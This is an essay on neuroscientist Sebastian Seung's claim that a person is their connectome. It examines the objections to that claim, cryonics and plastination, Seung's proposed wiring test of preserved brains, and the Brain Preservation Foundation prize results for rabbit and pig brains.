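# Sebastian Seung on Cryonics, Mind Uploading and Transhumanism

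## Seung's claim that a person is their connectome

Sebastian Seung is an American neuroscientist at Princeton University who maps the wiring of brains, meaning which nerve cells connect to which. In a 2010 TEDGlobal talk and then a popular book, *Connectome: How the Brain's Wiring Makes Us Who We Are* (2012), he proposed that this wiring holds a person's memories and perhaps their character. Most of the book introduces neuroscience, but the last two chapters and the epilogue discuss death and how people might escape it. If people are their wiring, saving the wiring of a dead brain might save the person too. Seung asked whether anyone could do that, and whether a computer might one day run the saved wiring.

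Cryonics means storing legally dead people at very low temperature in the hope of reviving them later. Plastination, a rival method, fixes tissue chemically and replaces its water with resin so that it keeps without refrigeration. A whole-brain emulation would be a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Emulating a person's brain is also called mind uploading. Much of the enthusiasm for these ideas comes from transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, including death.

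Seung took a doctorate in theoretical physics at Harvard, learned the mathematics of neural networks at Bell Laboratories, and became a full professor at MIT for his theories of how neurons might work together. By 2005 he had lost faith in that work, because nobody could look inside a brain and check it. Gareth Cook reports in the New York Times Magazine's *Sebastian Seung’s Quest to Map the Human Brain* (2015) that a mentor, David Tank, advised Seung to drop theory and write software that could trace neurons through the images from a new microscope in Heidelberg. Colleagues at MIT whispered that he had gone off the rails, and in 2010 the Howard Hughes Medical Institute withdrew its funding for his lab.

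Seung moved to Princeton in 2014 and later also ran Samsung's research arm. His lab's methods led to the first wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, published in 2024. According to the Seung Lab's *Welcome to the Connectomic Era*, the group has closed its image-analysis effort and now works on interpreting wiring diagrams, while taking part in a project to map a whole mouse brain. A mouse brain is about a thousand times larger than a fly's, and a human brain is about a thousand times larger than a mouse's.

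### The hypothesis

A neuron is a nerve cell with long, thin branches that carry electrical signals. Two neurons may form a synapse where their branches touch. At a synapse, one cell releases a chemical, called a neurotransmitter, that acts on the other. A connectome is the complete map of the connections between the neurons of a nervous system. To make one, researchers cut the tissue into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. They stack the images, follow every branch from one slice to the next, and note which two cells meet at each synapse.

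When Seung gave his talk, *C. elegans* was the only animal with a finished connectome. It is a worm a millimetre long, with about 300 neurons and 7,000 connections, and a team took more than a dozen years to trace them. A human brain has something like 100 billion neurons, and estimates of its connections start at around 100 trillion.

In his 2010 talk, *I am my connectome*, Seung had the audience chant the title. He meant that the connections between neurons store a person's memories, and maybe their personality and intellect. He then told the audience, "I didn't ask you to chant it because it's true." He wanted them to remember it. He said nobody knew whether it was correct, because nobody had ever had the technology to test it.

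Seung has stated the idea in a weaker and a stronger form. In an interview with Cook, *Reverse Engineering the Human Brain*, he suggested that perhaps minds differ because connectomes differ, and then put it another way: "You are your connectome." Taken literally, the second version is hard to defend, since a wiring diagram does not think or feel. The first requires only that the differences between people lie in their connections. Much of what makes a brain work could lie outside the wiring, as long as it is much the same in everyone. The weaker claim is also roughly what a believer in preservation needs, because a future engineer could learn what human brains have in common from other brains, and only what is peculiar to the dead person would have to survive in that person's tissue.

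Genes alone cannot account for who a person is, because nobody is born with the memory of a first kiss or the ability to play a sonata. Experience does change the connectome, so the connectome could in principle account for these things. Seung argues that neural activity, the electrical and chemical signals passing among neurons, encodes thoughts and perceptions and also changes the connections between neurons. Even identical twins therefore end up with different connectomes. In the book he sorts the changes into four kinds: neurons strengthen or weaken existing synapses, create or eliminate synapses, and grow or retract branches, and whole neurons appear or disappear.

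### The river and the riverbed

If the self consisted of neural activity, all of this would matter little for the dead, because activity stops soon after blood flow does. Seung answers with a metaphor he has used in the talk, the book and interviews. The nineteenth-century psychologist William James wrote of the stream of consciousness, and Seung adds that every stream has a bed. Neural activity is the constantly moving water, and the connectome is the bed that directs it from moment to moment. Over years, the water slowly reshapes the bed.

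The Marginalian's *Connectome* (2012) reprints passages from the book's introduction that describe two corresponding selves. One gets angry, cheers up, and thinks about household chores. The other keeps childhood memories for a lifetime and persists through dreamless sleep. In Scientific American's *The Age of Connectome*, Seung illustrates the difference with the old joke about quitting smoking every day. Putting down one cigarette is a change in activity, whereas quitting for life probably takes a change in the connectome. He admits in the same interview that neuroscientists are "really in the dark" about the stable self and do not know how the four kinds of change produce a new skill or a memory.

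If the stable self is the one that counts, then a brain that has stopped may still hold a person, as a dry riverbed still has its shape. Seung concluded in the talk that anyone who believes the hypothesis must accept that death is the destruction of the connectome, which need not happen at the moment the heart stops. This led him to propose looking for the connectome of a frozen brain.

As evidence that a self can survive a halt in brain activity, Seung points to near-death stories, and Cook retells Anna Bågenholm's at length. In May 1999 Bågenholm, a 29-year-old Swedish doctor, was skiing with two colleagues near Narvik in northern Norway when she fell through the ice on a stream. She found an air pocket and stayed conscious for about 40 minutes before her heart stopped. Rescuers cut her out after 80 minutes in the water and gave her CPR during the hour-long helicopter flight to the hospital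 in Tromsø, where her temperature was 13.7 °C. Doctors ran her blood through a machine that warmed it, and her heart beat again more than two and a half hours after she came out of the stream. *Resuscitation from accidental hypothermia of 13.7 degrees C with circulatory arrest* (Lancet, 2000) reports that nine hours of resuscitation and stabilisation led to a good physical and mental recovery. She woke paralysed from the neck down, but the paralysis passed, and she was back at work that October. Ten years later she had minor nerve symptoms in her hands and feet.

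She was lucky, but others have survived in similar conditions. *Nobody is dead until warm and dead* (2014) reviews 34 hypothermic patients whose hearts had stopped and whom the same hospital rewarmed between 1985 and 2013. None of those treated before 1999 survived, but nine of the 24 treated from then on did. Surgeons sometimes induce a similar state by deeply cooling a patient and halting the circulation, and long-term memories survive this too.

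Bågenholm's recovery suggests that whatever stores a person's memories does not need continuous neural activity to maintain it. This supports Seung's claim and is strong evidence against the idea that the self is only neural activity. But it does not show that memories are stored in the brain's wiring rather than in some other lasting feature of brain tissue. If long-term memory were stored in molecules inside the synapse, Bågenholm would still have woken up with hers. Her case also differs from that of a cryonics patient, because her brain cooled before her heart stopped, so its cells needed very little oxygen, and it never came close to freezing.

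Separating wiring from the alternatives would require reading a memory off a connectome, which Seung proposed in the talk as the direct test of his hypothesis. A pianist's memory of a sonata might consist of a chain of neurons in which each group sets off the next. In a real connectome the chain would be scrambled among other neurons. If a computer could unscramble it, the order of the neurons would predict the order in which they fire when the pianist recalls the piece, and experimenters could check the prediction against recordings of neural activity. By 2015 Seung was planning to look for a specific memory in a mouse with Tank and the Nobel laureate Richard Axel, and his lab still lists the reconstruction of mouse memory circuits among its projects.

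### Whether wiring is enough

Many neuroscientists who admired the book disagreed with its central claim. In a review for *Nature*, quoted in the blog post *Our connectomes 'R Us?* (2012), Christof Koch wrote that biologists had known the worm's connectome for 25 years and yet "we are far from reading its mind", because they did not understand how its nerve cells work. Koch also objected to treating neurons as simple nodes, since they process their inputs in complex ways over time. In autism and schizophrenia, which Seung attributes to faulty wiring, researchers have found faults inside neurons and in the glial cells that support them.

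Seung's answer on the worm was not very good. In April 2012 he debated Anthony Movshon, a neuroscientist at New York University, before an audience at Columbia. According to the blog post *Brainbrawl round-up* (2012), Seung argued that the worm was a special case because recording from its neurons is technically difficult. The science writer Carl Zimmer, one of the moderators, replied that this difficulty should not matter if the hypothesis were true.

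Zimmer's reply works well against anyone who thinks a wiring diagram can be understood on its own, but it has less force against the claim that the wiring stores something. Cook compares a connectome without activity data to Egyptian hieroglyphs before the Rosetta Stone. The comparison helps Seung more than it might appear to, because the inscriptions had meaning even when nobody could read them. Seung expects the key to be general. In Eyewire's *Q&A with Sebastian Seung*, he says that someone who knew the code should be able to work out, from the connections in one area of a bird's brain, how its neurons fire when it recalls its song, and that the code would be the same for all birds. If he is right, Koch's worm shows that biologists lack a key they could eventually get from living worms. It doesn't show that the wiring is missing anything about the individual.

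The distinction between general and individual information also matters for the other objections. Daniel Levitin, who reviewed the book warmly in the *Wall Street Journal*, thought that wiring was not enough without the brain's precise chemistry at the time and the rules by which experience changes connections. The rules seem general, so researchers could recover them by studying other brains. The chemistry is a harder problem. Some of it reflects mood and alertness, which are temporary and which nobody would expect to recover, but some of it may be more lasting.

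Noah Hutton reports in *Brain Brawl* that at Columbia, Movshon brought up Todd Sacktor's research, which suggests that molecular switches within neurons and at the synapse help to maintain memories. A connectome would not show these switches. In Times Higher Education's review of *Connectome*, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte similarly argued that the map may omit something essential if minds depend on dynamics unique to each neuron, or on substances diffusing outside the connections. These seem to me the strongest objections to Seung's claim.

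If part of a memory is stored in the molecular state of particular synapses, that state is unique to the person, so it can't be filled in from another brain. A preserved brain could then keep every connection and still have lost that part of the memory.

Eve Marder of Brandeis University has the most direct experimental case against inferring function from structure. She studies the network of about 30 neurons that controls the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Neuromodulators, signalling chemicals that spread across whole regions of a nervous system, can fundamentally change what such a circuit does without changing its wiring. The network also keeps working under a wide range of internal settings. Introducing an interview with her, the host of the podcast Brain Inspired said this makes it nearly impossible to look at the network and infer how it produces its output. In *From the connectome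 to brain function* (2013), Marder and Cornelia Bargmann, who works on the worm, reviewed the invertebrate circuits with known wiring and asked what else a researcher would need in order to understand them. Marder told Cook that the connectome is "absolutely necessary and completely insufficient" for understanding the brain.

Seung agreed. "Necessary," he told Cook, "is still a pretty strong word, right?"

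The reply is a fair defence of Seung's research programme, since nobody in this dispute thinks that wiring diagrams are useless, and Movshon's quarrel was largely over whether mapping them was the best way to proceed. It is a weaker defence of "I am my connectome", because Seung concedes a good deal in making it. Marder was talking about what scientists need in order to understand a brain, and Seung could accept her verdict while holding that the wiring stores everything individual about a person. But he would then need some reason to think that what the map omits is the same in everyone, and Marder's work on crustaceans doesn't provide one.

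The concession affects the two parts of his argument about the dead differently. In the talk he reasoned that if freezing has erased the connectome, no future civilisation can recover the memories. This requires only that the connectome be necessary. If the connectome is intact, he said, "we cannot ridicule the claims of cryonics so easily". He was right to draw a much weaker conclusion here, because recovering a person from intact wiring would require the wiring to be sufficient, at least for whatever makes that person different from anyone else.

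## Cryonics, plastination and the test Seung proposed

The second-to-last chapter of *Connectome*, "To Freeze or to Pickle?", opens with gambling, then describes a warehouse in Scottsdale, Arizona, where the Alcor Life Extension Foundation keeps its dead members in tall insulated tanks of liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. When Seung wrote the book, Alcor had about a thousand living members and a hundred dead ones. It charged $200,000 to preserve a body or $80,000 for a head alone, due at legal death. Centauri Dreams' *Do You Really Want to Live Forever?* (2024) puts the number of dead at a little over 200, roughly double the earlier figure, with another 200 at the Cryonics Institute in Michigan.

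Most Alcor members choose to have only their heads preserved, and Seung agrees that the brain is the part that matters. A man who receives a stranger's heart is still himself. If surgeons could give him the stranger's brain instead, his friends would meet someone who remembered nothing about them, and it would make more sense to say that the stranger had received a new body.

### Ettinger's wager

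The physicist Robert Ettinger popularized cryonics in the 1960s with his best-selling book *The Prospect of Immortality*. Seung compares the case for joining Alcor to an argument by the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal. Pascal thought that nobody could prove God exists, but that believing was still the better bet, because heaven is infinitely valuable and any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, is infinity. Similarly, nobody can prove that reviving the dead will always be impossible. If the chance is above zero and eternal life is infinitely valuable, then joining for $200,000 is a bargain. Seung calls this argument Ettinger's Wager, with technology in the place of God.

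Seung doesn't accept this argument. Nothing in our universe is truly infinite, he writes, so a rational buyer has to estimate the actual numbers. Revival might be possible in principle and still take more energy than the known universe contains. It might take a million years of progress, and Alcor may not last that long. The infinite version of the argument would also justify any scheme that offered eternal life, however silly.

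Seung's best-known line on the subject follows from this: "At the present time, cryonics is closer to religion than to science." He says it rests on faith rather than evidence, because cryonicists expect a future civilisation to resurrect them only because they believe that technological progress has no limits. Seung objects to their reasons but never says that revival is impossible, and he shares their premise that bodies and brains are machines, which someone might in principle repair. He wants an estimate of the odds based on facts about preserved brains.

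### What each method does to a brain

Ice is the main danger in ordinary freezing. Ice inside a cell kills it, though biologists are not sure why. Fertility clinics and blood banks avoid this by adding a protective chemical such as glycerol and then cooling slowly, by about one degree a minute. The water outside the cells freezes first. The remaining liquid becomes saltier and draws water out of the cells, so their contents also become saltier and resist freezing. But the concentrated salt also damages the cells. Sperm survive the process well and eggs and embryos less well, but it has not worked for whole organs. In a brain, ice growing between the cells can also push aside or tear their thin branches.

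Vitrification avoids ice. With enough antifreeze in the tissue, water sets into a glass, a solid whose molecules stay as disordered as they were in the liquid. A single cell can vitrify with little antifreeze if it cools very fast. An organ cannot cool that fast, so technicians must pump a much stronger solution through its blood vessels. Greg Fahy of the company 21st Century Medicine spent decades on the problem. In 2009 he reported that his team had vitrified a rabbit kidney at −135 °C, rewarmed it and transplanted it, after which it worked for weeks. Scientific American's *Can Our Minds Live Forever?* also describes this work. Alcor adopted vitrification because of Fahy's research. Nobody has done the same with a brain or a body, and Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* states that no complex organism has gone through the full procedure and been revived.

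Vitrified tissue needs constant cold. At −196 °C chemical reactions almost stop, and the physicist Peter Mazur estimated that cells should keep for thousands of years before stray radiation ruins them. Someone has to keep topping up the nitrogen, but *Chemical Brain Preservation and Human Suspended Animation* (de Wolf, 2013) reports that Alcor calculates deliveries could stop for at least three months before its patients' brains began to warm dangerously. Aschwin de Wolf edits Alcor's magazine and was arguing for cryopreservation over chemical preservation.

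Plastination preserves the brain without liquid nitrogen. In 1986 Eric Drexler, an early writer on nanotechnology, suggested preserving brains chemically, and Charles Olson independently proposed it two years later in "A Possible Cure for Death". Olson thought the process might cost less than a funeral. Technicians pump a fixative such as formaldehyde through the blood vessels, which links the cells' molecules together and holds them in place. A second chemical, osmium tetroxide, fixes the fats in the cell membranes. Alcohol then replaces the water, resin replaces the alcohol, and the resin hardens in an oven. Seung compares the result to an insect in amber.

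The process leaves every cell dead by any present-day standard, and nobody knows how to undo the links. Size is another obstacle. De Wolf works through a German group's recipe for a mouse brain, which soaks for 268 hours in a series of baths. A human brain is about 14 times as wide, and soaking time grows with the square of the distance, so the same recipe would take about six years (14 × 14 × 268 hours). The resin would probably set in the outer layers long before it reached the middle. A large brain would need every chemical delivered through its blood vessels, and in 2013 nobody had a way to do that.

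Delay after death makes both methods less effective. Small vessels begin to block soon after blood stops flowing, so the chemicals technicians pump in later don't reach all of the tissue. The parts they miss fill with ice in a vitrified brain, but the cold keeps them from deteriorating further. In a plastinated brain, they may keep rotting at room temperature. Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who built a machine for slicing brains, planned to avoid delay by having his own brain plastinated while he was still healthy. Seung points out that the law would probably treat anyone who helped him as assisting a suicide.

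### The connectome test

Alcor usually cannot treat its patients without delay. In the summer of 2012, a 90-year-old man died in Las Vegas before his family had finished the paperwork. A mortuary gave him an anticoagulant and cooled him. An Alcor employee arrived about 22 hours after his heart stopped, and Alcor began treating him in Scottsdale up to six hours after that. Alcor's magazine, *Cryonics* (2012), published his case in the same issue as two reviews of Seung's book.

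The man was dead by the usual definition, which Seung points out depends on what doctors can do at the time, because it requires that death be irreversible. A stopped heart, for example, is often no longer final. Seung instead defines death as the destruction of the connectome, which the book calls "connectome death". This definition would not change with medicine. Cryonicists already had a similar standard. In *Human Cryopreservation Procedures*, De Wolf and Platt (2019) ask that a preserved brain still allow someone to reconstruct its original structure, and they trace this standard to a 1989 paper by Ralph Merkle. Seung's version has the advantage that researchers could check it with a microscope.

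In the book, Seung proposes testing a vitrified brain instead of the frozen one from his talk. He supposes that nobody should start with a human, and suggests that Alcor members who have had their dogs and cats vitrified might donate a pet's brain to science. Researchers would warm the brain, wash out the antifreeze, and fix, stain and embed the tissue in resin, as they do with any sample for an electron microscope. Then they would slice it and try to trace the wiring.

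Much of the damage they would see doesn't matter for this purpose. A few hours after death, the mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy, look damaged and the DNA has clumped, but synapses still look intact. The branches are harder to judge. Most looked whole in the published cross-sections, but some didn't, and a two-dimensional picture can't show whether a branch is broken or damaged only on the surface.

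If a single branch has snapped and its two loose ends face each other across a small gap, a tracer can still join them. Seung therefore asks only that preservation be good enough to infer what was connected to what. He worries about clusters of breaks, where many loose ends lie side by side and nothing shows which ones belong together.

Tracing errors add up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that an axon, the long branch that carries a neuron's signals away, has 20 breaks, and that a tracer rejoins each one correctly 99% of the time. The chance of tracing the whole axon correctly is 0.99^20, or about 82%. At 90% accuracy per break, it falls to about 12%. To trace 99% of such axons correctly, the tracer could make only one mistake in about 2,000 breaks. Tracing is even harder when breaks are clustered. If five axons snap at the same spot and their ends look alike, there are 120 ways to pair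 them up, and with ten axons there are more than three million.

A failed test would rule out reviving someone's memories only if Seung is right that memories depend on the wiring. If they were stored in molecules inside the neurons, some trace of them could outlast the connections, although it's hard to see how anyone could use it without knowing which cells signaled to which.

A success would prove much less, as Seung himself says. Suppose an Alcor member gives herself a 2% chance of coming back with her memories and a 50% chance that her wiring will survive. If Seung's hypothesis is true, learning that the wiring would not survive would lower her chance of coming back to zero. Learning that it would survive would only double that chance to 4%, because the wiring may still not be enough, repair may be impossible, or Alcor may go bankrupt.

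The choice of brain matters too. A cat that technicians vitrified minutes after its heart stopped could pass the test easily, but that would be very weak evidence about the man from Las Vegas.

### How cryonicists answered

Seung's book got a mixed reception on LessWrong, a forum about rational thinking where cryonics has many supporters. On 8 February 2012, lukeprog (2012) announced it there in *New book from leading neuroscientist in support of cryonics and mind uploading*, writing that transhumanism was continuing its march into the mainstream. A commenter called iceman, who had signed up with Alcor, bought the book, skipped to the end and was less impressed. Iceman objected that Seung's description of Alcor's members matched nobody iceman knew, and that the chapter took the comparison with Pascal seriously. Iceman still thought the treatment was better than a popular science book was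 likely to give, and someone else was amazed that such a "horrendous" treatment could be better than most.

The objection about Pascal is familiar on LessWrong. According to this objection, Pascal's bet is flawed because nothing supports the probability, and people too readily dismiss any gamble with a big prize by comparing it to his. That is a good point, but Seung mostly agrees with it. He brings up the infinite jackpot to reject it, then asks for the same kind of estimate that iceman would want.

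De Wolf's review is the most careful reply. He praises the book's account of identity and says cryonicists could mistake most of it for an introduction to their own philosophy, but he dislikes the religious framing of cryonics. He sees cryonics as an experimental medical procedure in which doctors stabilise a patient now and leave the treatment to future doctors. He argues that plenty of ordinary medicine also goes ahead without conclusive evidence, and nobody calls it a religion. He adds that Ettinger never offered a pure wager, since his book reviewed the evidence of its day, and that cryonicists have since spent a good deal of money gathering more.

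They had examined preserved brain tissue. Cryonics Archive's *Cryopreservation of the Brain* describes a 1995 study in which researchers treated dogs with antifreeze, using an older method on some and a longer, gentler one on others. They stored the animals for 18 months, then warmed them and examined brain samples under light and electron microscopes. The gentler method did considerably less damage, but it still did some. But in the talk transcribed as diyhpl.us' *Verifiable brain preservation*, an Alcor member recalls that when he asked what his own brain would look like after the procedure, he was referred to papers on half-millimetre slices of hippocampus.

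"Faith" is therefore too harsh a word for people who keep dogs in storage for a year and a half to study the effects. But Seung was right about the evidence that mattered most to his question, because pictures of samples cannot show whether anyone could trace a neuron across a preserved brain.

He also guessed that many Alcor members would rather not know. Alcor's leaders, at least, didn't act that way. The foundation invited him to its fortieth-anniversary conference in Scottsdale, and its president, Max More, wrote in *Cryonics* that he was "especially pleased" when Seung accepted. Seung had the last talk on the programme for Saturday, 20 October 2012, titled "Connectomics and Cryonics", followed by 25 minutes of discussion.

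Several of the cryonicists' replies do not address Seung's test. Whether cryonics is medicine or religion, for example, does not affect what a microscope would find. De Wolf also says that no experiment can remove all the uncertainty, because a procedure without uncertainty would be suspended animation rather than cryonics. Seung had already conceded this when he said that intact wiring would prove nothing about revival.

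R. Michael Perry, who wrote the magazine's second review, raised a possibility that Seung had left out: a person might be more than a connectome, and cryonics might preserve the rest as well. A search for connections would not detect that. De Wolf would rather test whether the tissue still works after warming, which would cover the wiring and anything else that mattered. That would be a much better test, but no one can carry it out on a whole brain.

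De Wolf's point about inference bears more directly on Seung's proposal. In a column in the same issue, he distinguishes damage from obliteration and argues that someone could still work out a badly damaged brain's original state many hours, perhaps days, after death. He later suggested studying how particular injuries change the tissue, so that researchers could reason backwards from the damage. Seung also allows for inference, but the more of it one allows, the harder it becomes for cryonics to fail the test. Today's software might fail to trace neurons in tissue that a better method could read. Taken far enough, this argument would protect cryonics from any result, so the experimenters would need to say in advance what pattern of breaks they would accept as connectome death.

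The remaining practical difficulty is seeing the synapses in a vitrified brain. The antifreeze draws out so much water that the neurons pack tightly together and the tissue turns very dark under the electron microscope, which makes even surviving synapses hard to see. De Wolf reports that the shrinkage usually persists after the antifreeze is washed out. A plastinated brain avoids this problem because it has already gone through the steps microscopists use to prepare samples. If a team failed to trace the connections in a vitrified brain, it would still have to find out whether they were gone or only too compressed to see.

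## What tests of preserved brains have shown

A prize for passing much the same test already existed when Seung's book came out. Kenneth Hayworth, the neuroscientist who planned to have his own brain plastinated, had co-founded a charity, the Brain Preservation Foundation. In 2010 the entrepreneur Saar Wilf pledged $100,000 for the first team to preserve a whole brain with its wiring intact.

The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Rules for the Brain Preservation Technology Prize* (2010) divided the contest into two stages. A quarter of the money would go to the first team to preserve a mouse brain, or one of similar size, by any method that worked in a laboratory. To win the rest, a team had to preserve a large brain, such as a pig's, with surgery that a hospital could perform on a dying patient, perhaps for less than $20,000. In both stages, the team had to make a convincing case that the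 brain would stay preserved for more than 100 years, publish its method in a peer-reviewed journal, and succeed twice, the second time in front of someone from the foundation.

Examiners would cut through the brain at 1 mm intervals and check each exposed face under an electron microscope, which meant 5 to 10 faces for a mouse and 30 to 50 for a pig. They would also image at least three blocks in three dimensions, each at least 10 micrometres (a hundredth of a millimetre) on a side. Every branch and synapse in the blocks had to be traceable. Both checks are needed because when a chemical fails to reach part of a brain, a whole patch of tissue spoils, and three perfect blocks could easily come from outside that patch.

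Seung joined the foundation's advisory board. The foundation's *Judges* page lists Hayworth and Seung as the panel, but not which rounds each judged. Prisco (2016), in *The Small Mammal Brain Preservation Prize Has Been Won*, calls them the two official judges of the first award. For the second award, the foundation credits a "judging committee" without naming its members. Seung was probably on it, since the panel has no other members, but only his part in the first round is on record.

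The judging was less independent than for most scientific prizes. Hayworth ran the foundation, collected the samples and did much of the microscopy, and the foundation had helped fund the experiments that won. However, the foundation put its three-dimensional images online for anyone to download.

### Fixing the brain before cooling it

By 2012 two teams were competing. Shawn Mikula, working in Germany, was embedding mouse brains in plastic, and Greg Fahy's company, 21st Century Medicine, was using vitrification alone. Fahy's team could prevent ice, but the antifreeze shrank the brain to half its size. In 2015 both teams were still stuck. Aurelia Song, a recent MIT graduate who then published as Robert McIntyre, joined Fahy's company and tried combining the two approaches.

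*21st Century Medicine's Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation*, from the foundation, describes the steps. Technicians first pump a fixative, glutaraldehyde, through the brain's blood vessels. It links proteins together and stops almost all decay within minutes. After an hour the brain is stable enough to sit at room temperature for days, so the technicians can add the antifreeze at whatever speed and temperature suit the tissue, which avoids the shrinkage. Then they vitrify the brain at −135 °C.

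On 25 September 2015, Hayworth and Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, watched the team pump glutaraldehyde into the arteries of a live rabbit. The brain spent one night in the freezer, and Hayworth saw it come out solid. According to the foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Rabbit Brain Evaluation Images*, he imaged three blocks in three dimensions, two from the cortex and one from the striatum, a region deeper in the brain. He also took ordinary electron microscope pictures of hundreds of other regions. The evaluation took four months.

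Mikula had entered a mouse brain at the same time, but Hayworth found damage in its core and disqualified it. In February 2016 the judges gave Song's team the small-mammal prize of $26,735. The foundation's *Newly invented Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation procedure wins Brain Preservation Prize* says the rabbit's neural circuits looked identical to those in brains that had been fixed but never vitrified. This is good evidence that the cooling and warming did no visible harm. No one has tested storage beyond a century, so the case for it is based on how little can change in vitrified tissue at −135 °C.

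The work on a pig brain took longer. Hayworth watched the brain being removed from storage, warmed and cut, and saw no sign of ice damage. He took stained sections away, chose one location more or less at random in each of four, and imaged those locations in three dimensions. The foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* describes the synapses as equivalent to those in other connectomics samples and reports that the neurons' branches "appear traceable". The worst flaw was abnormal clumps of fat inside cells, which did not seem to interfere with tracing. The team won the remaining $80,000 in March 2018.

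The four largest image volumes on that page add up to about 72,000 cubic micrometres, less than the volume of a grain of fine sand. One volume is only 7 micrometres deep. The sharpest files have a resolution of 16 nanometres, while the 2010 rules called for better than 10. However, the rules allowed the foundation to adapt its requirements, and the page shows only some of the images.

Even a volume this small contains thousands of segments of neural branches, so breaks scattered evenly through the brain would probably have shown up. Clusters of breaks, which worried Seung more, could be in regions nobody examined. Images of hundreds of regions make that less likely for the rabbit, but there is less published evidence for the pig. Nobody has traced a long axon from end to end in either brain.

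The foundation did not think the results justified offering the procedure to people. Its *Large Mammal BPF Prize Winning Announcement* (2018) states that a single laboratory demonstration cannot settle the quality control questions that a human procedure would raise. It adds that the crosslinks rule out biological revival, so the only hope left is to scan the brain and emulate it. In the foundation's *The prize win is a vindication of the idea of cryonics*, Hayworth's personal answer to whether cryonics organisations should start selling the new method right away is "a steadfast NO". They had spent years selling a procedure that had not met even his minimal expectations. But Hayworth does want doctors to consider the method, and by 2018 he was arguing that they should not withhold it from dying patients who want it if the science gives any support to the possibility of revival.

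### Vitrification alone

Alcor's patients do not get glutaraldehyde first, so we can learn little about their brains from either prize. No cryonics organisation entered the contest. Fahy's company entered a brain preserved by vitrification alone, using a technique Hayworth considered probably the best of its kind, but it failed to meet the criteria. In the talk on diyhpl.us, Hayworth says this does not mean the method destroys everything. The team had avoided ice, but the shrunken tissue was too compressed to judge.

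In 2026 Fahy and his colleagues published a closer examination, *Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification*. They filled rabbit brains with M22, the antifreeze mixture that Alcor uses, then vitrified, warmed and fixed them. They found no visible ice damage, and the overall structure had survived. But the brains had again shrunk enough to distort and hide anatomical detail.

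They also examined pieces of a human brain. Stephen Coles, a gerontologist who had advised the Brain Preservation Foundation, died in December 2014. He had agreed to let Fahy take samples from his preserved brain and test them. The samples did not form ice when cooled. Futurism's *Wake Up Buddy* reports that Fahy found his friend's brain astonishingly well preserved.

That verdict does not settle whether Coles's wiring survived. As a review of the paper titled *Honey, I shrunk the brain* points out, the team rehydrated the human tissue but examined it only under a light microscope, which cannot show whether the connections are traceable. Lack of blood flow had also injured the brain before preservation. Fahy has shown that Alcor's antifreeze can prevent ice in human cortex, but vitrification alone has still not passed a connectome test.

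Cryonicists such as de Wolf care more about whether the tissue still works, and there is now some evidence on that from mice. German, Akdas and colleagues (2026) vitrified whole mouse brains, warmed them, and briefly recovered some function in the hippocampus, a region important for memory (*Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*).

Shrinkage was also the main obstacle for German and colleagues. When they raised the antifreeze concentration gradually, the brains fell to about 45% of their normal mass and the synapses did not respond. Alternating strong antifreeze with a solution that restored water kept the brains at full size, but they swelled when the team removed the antifreeze. The team settled on a schedule that allowed moderate shrinkage. Its success suggests that a brain can shrink somewhat without losing all its working connections.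 However, a human brain is about 3,000 times heavier than a mouse's and much harder to fill evenly with antifreeze.

### After an ordinary death

The prize-winning rabbit was alive when the glutaraldehyde reached its brain. Cryonics patients have to be legally dead before anyone can start.

Alcor tries to keep the gap short. According to Asterisk, Alcor tells whoever is at the deathbed to cool the body, inject a blood thinner, do chest compressions to keep blood moving, and call Alcor. When Alcor's team arrives, it connects the body to a heart bypass machine, cools it to near freezing while replacing the blood with a clear solution, and then slowly adds the antifreeze. This depends on somebody being there at the right time. mdarwin writes in *Decompacting Identity* that today's patients still get too little antifreeze and that large amounts of ice form in them.

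*Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains* (2026) helps to separate the damage done by death from the damage done by storage. The researchers added antifreeze to donated human brains already fixed with aldehyde, stored them at −20 °C and then washed the antifreeze out. In their first experiment, with one donor's tissue, they compared samples from the cortex and thalamus with others that had stayed in fixative. The grey matter looked much the same in both sets, and both had flaws of the kind that tissue develops after death. Storage at −20 °C is much milder than vitrification, but the result suggests that for people who die in the usual way, most of the damage may happen before cold storage.

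Song founded the company Nectome to turn the prize-winning method into something people could use. By the spring of 2018, Nectome had taken more than $200,000 in deposits for a procedure that would have to kill its customers, and MIT Technology Review had reported on how the company was promoting itself. *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (Korosec, 2018) reports that the MIT Media Lab then cancelled a subcontract with the company.

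Over the following years, Nectome adapted the method to begin after death. In 2026 it released a preprint showing that it had preserved the fine structure of a whole pig brain this way. According to Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026), the protocol is meant for people who choose a physician-assisted death, as long as the chemicals start flowing quickly. The limit is about 10 minutes after death, according to a summary that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted.

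Physician-assisted death makes the 10-minute deadline realistic, because the time of death is known in advance and a surgical team can wait in the next room. It also avoids the legal problem with Hayworth's plan to be plastinated while still healthy, at least where assisted dying is legal and the patient qualifies. But the deadline rules out most of the ways people die. Alcor reached the man from Las Vegas after about 22 hours, more than a hundred times the limit. The evidence is still from pigs, so nobody can yet say how a human brain would look after the same treatment.

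### Whether the structure holds the memories

In September 2015, days before the rabbit experiment, MIT Technology Review published *The False Science of Cryonics*, an essay by Michael Hendricks, a McGill University neuroscientist who studies the worm *C. elegans*. He called reviving or simulating a frozen brain a false hope. His main argument, close to the one Movshon had made at Columbia, was that memories depend on molecular details of synapses that a wiring diagram does not show. He wrote that nobody was preserving those details in the dead or knew how to read them.

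Hayworth replied on the foundation's website. On the question of molecules, the foundation says in its account of the method that glutaraldehyde holds ion channels and receptors in place as well as cell membranes. Other researchers have mapped many kinds of protein in brain tissue fixed this way.

The later results answer part of Hendricks's essay. The pig brain shows that the fine structure of a large brain can be preserved, as far as anyone has looked. That result doesn't apply to the frozen patients he was writing about, because their brains were not treated the same way. The foundation has a reasonable case that molecules are preserved too, but it relies on other people's experiments, because the prize evaluation checked membranes, synapses and branches without measuring which proteins were at a given synapse. His point about reading out memories remains unanswered, because nobody has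 decoded a memory from a preserved brain.

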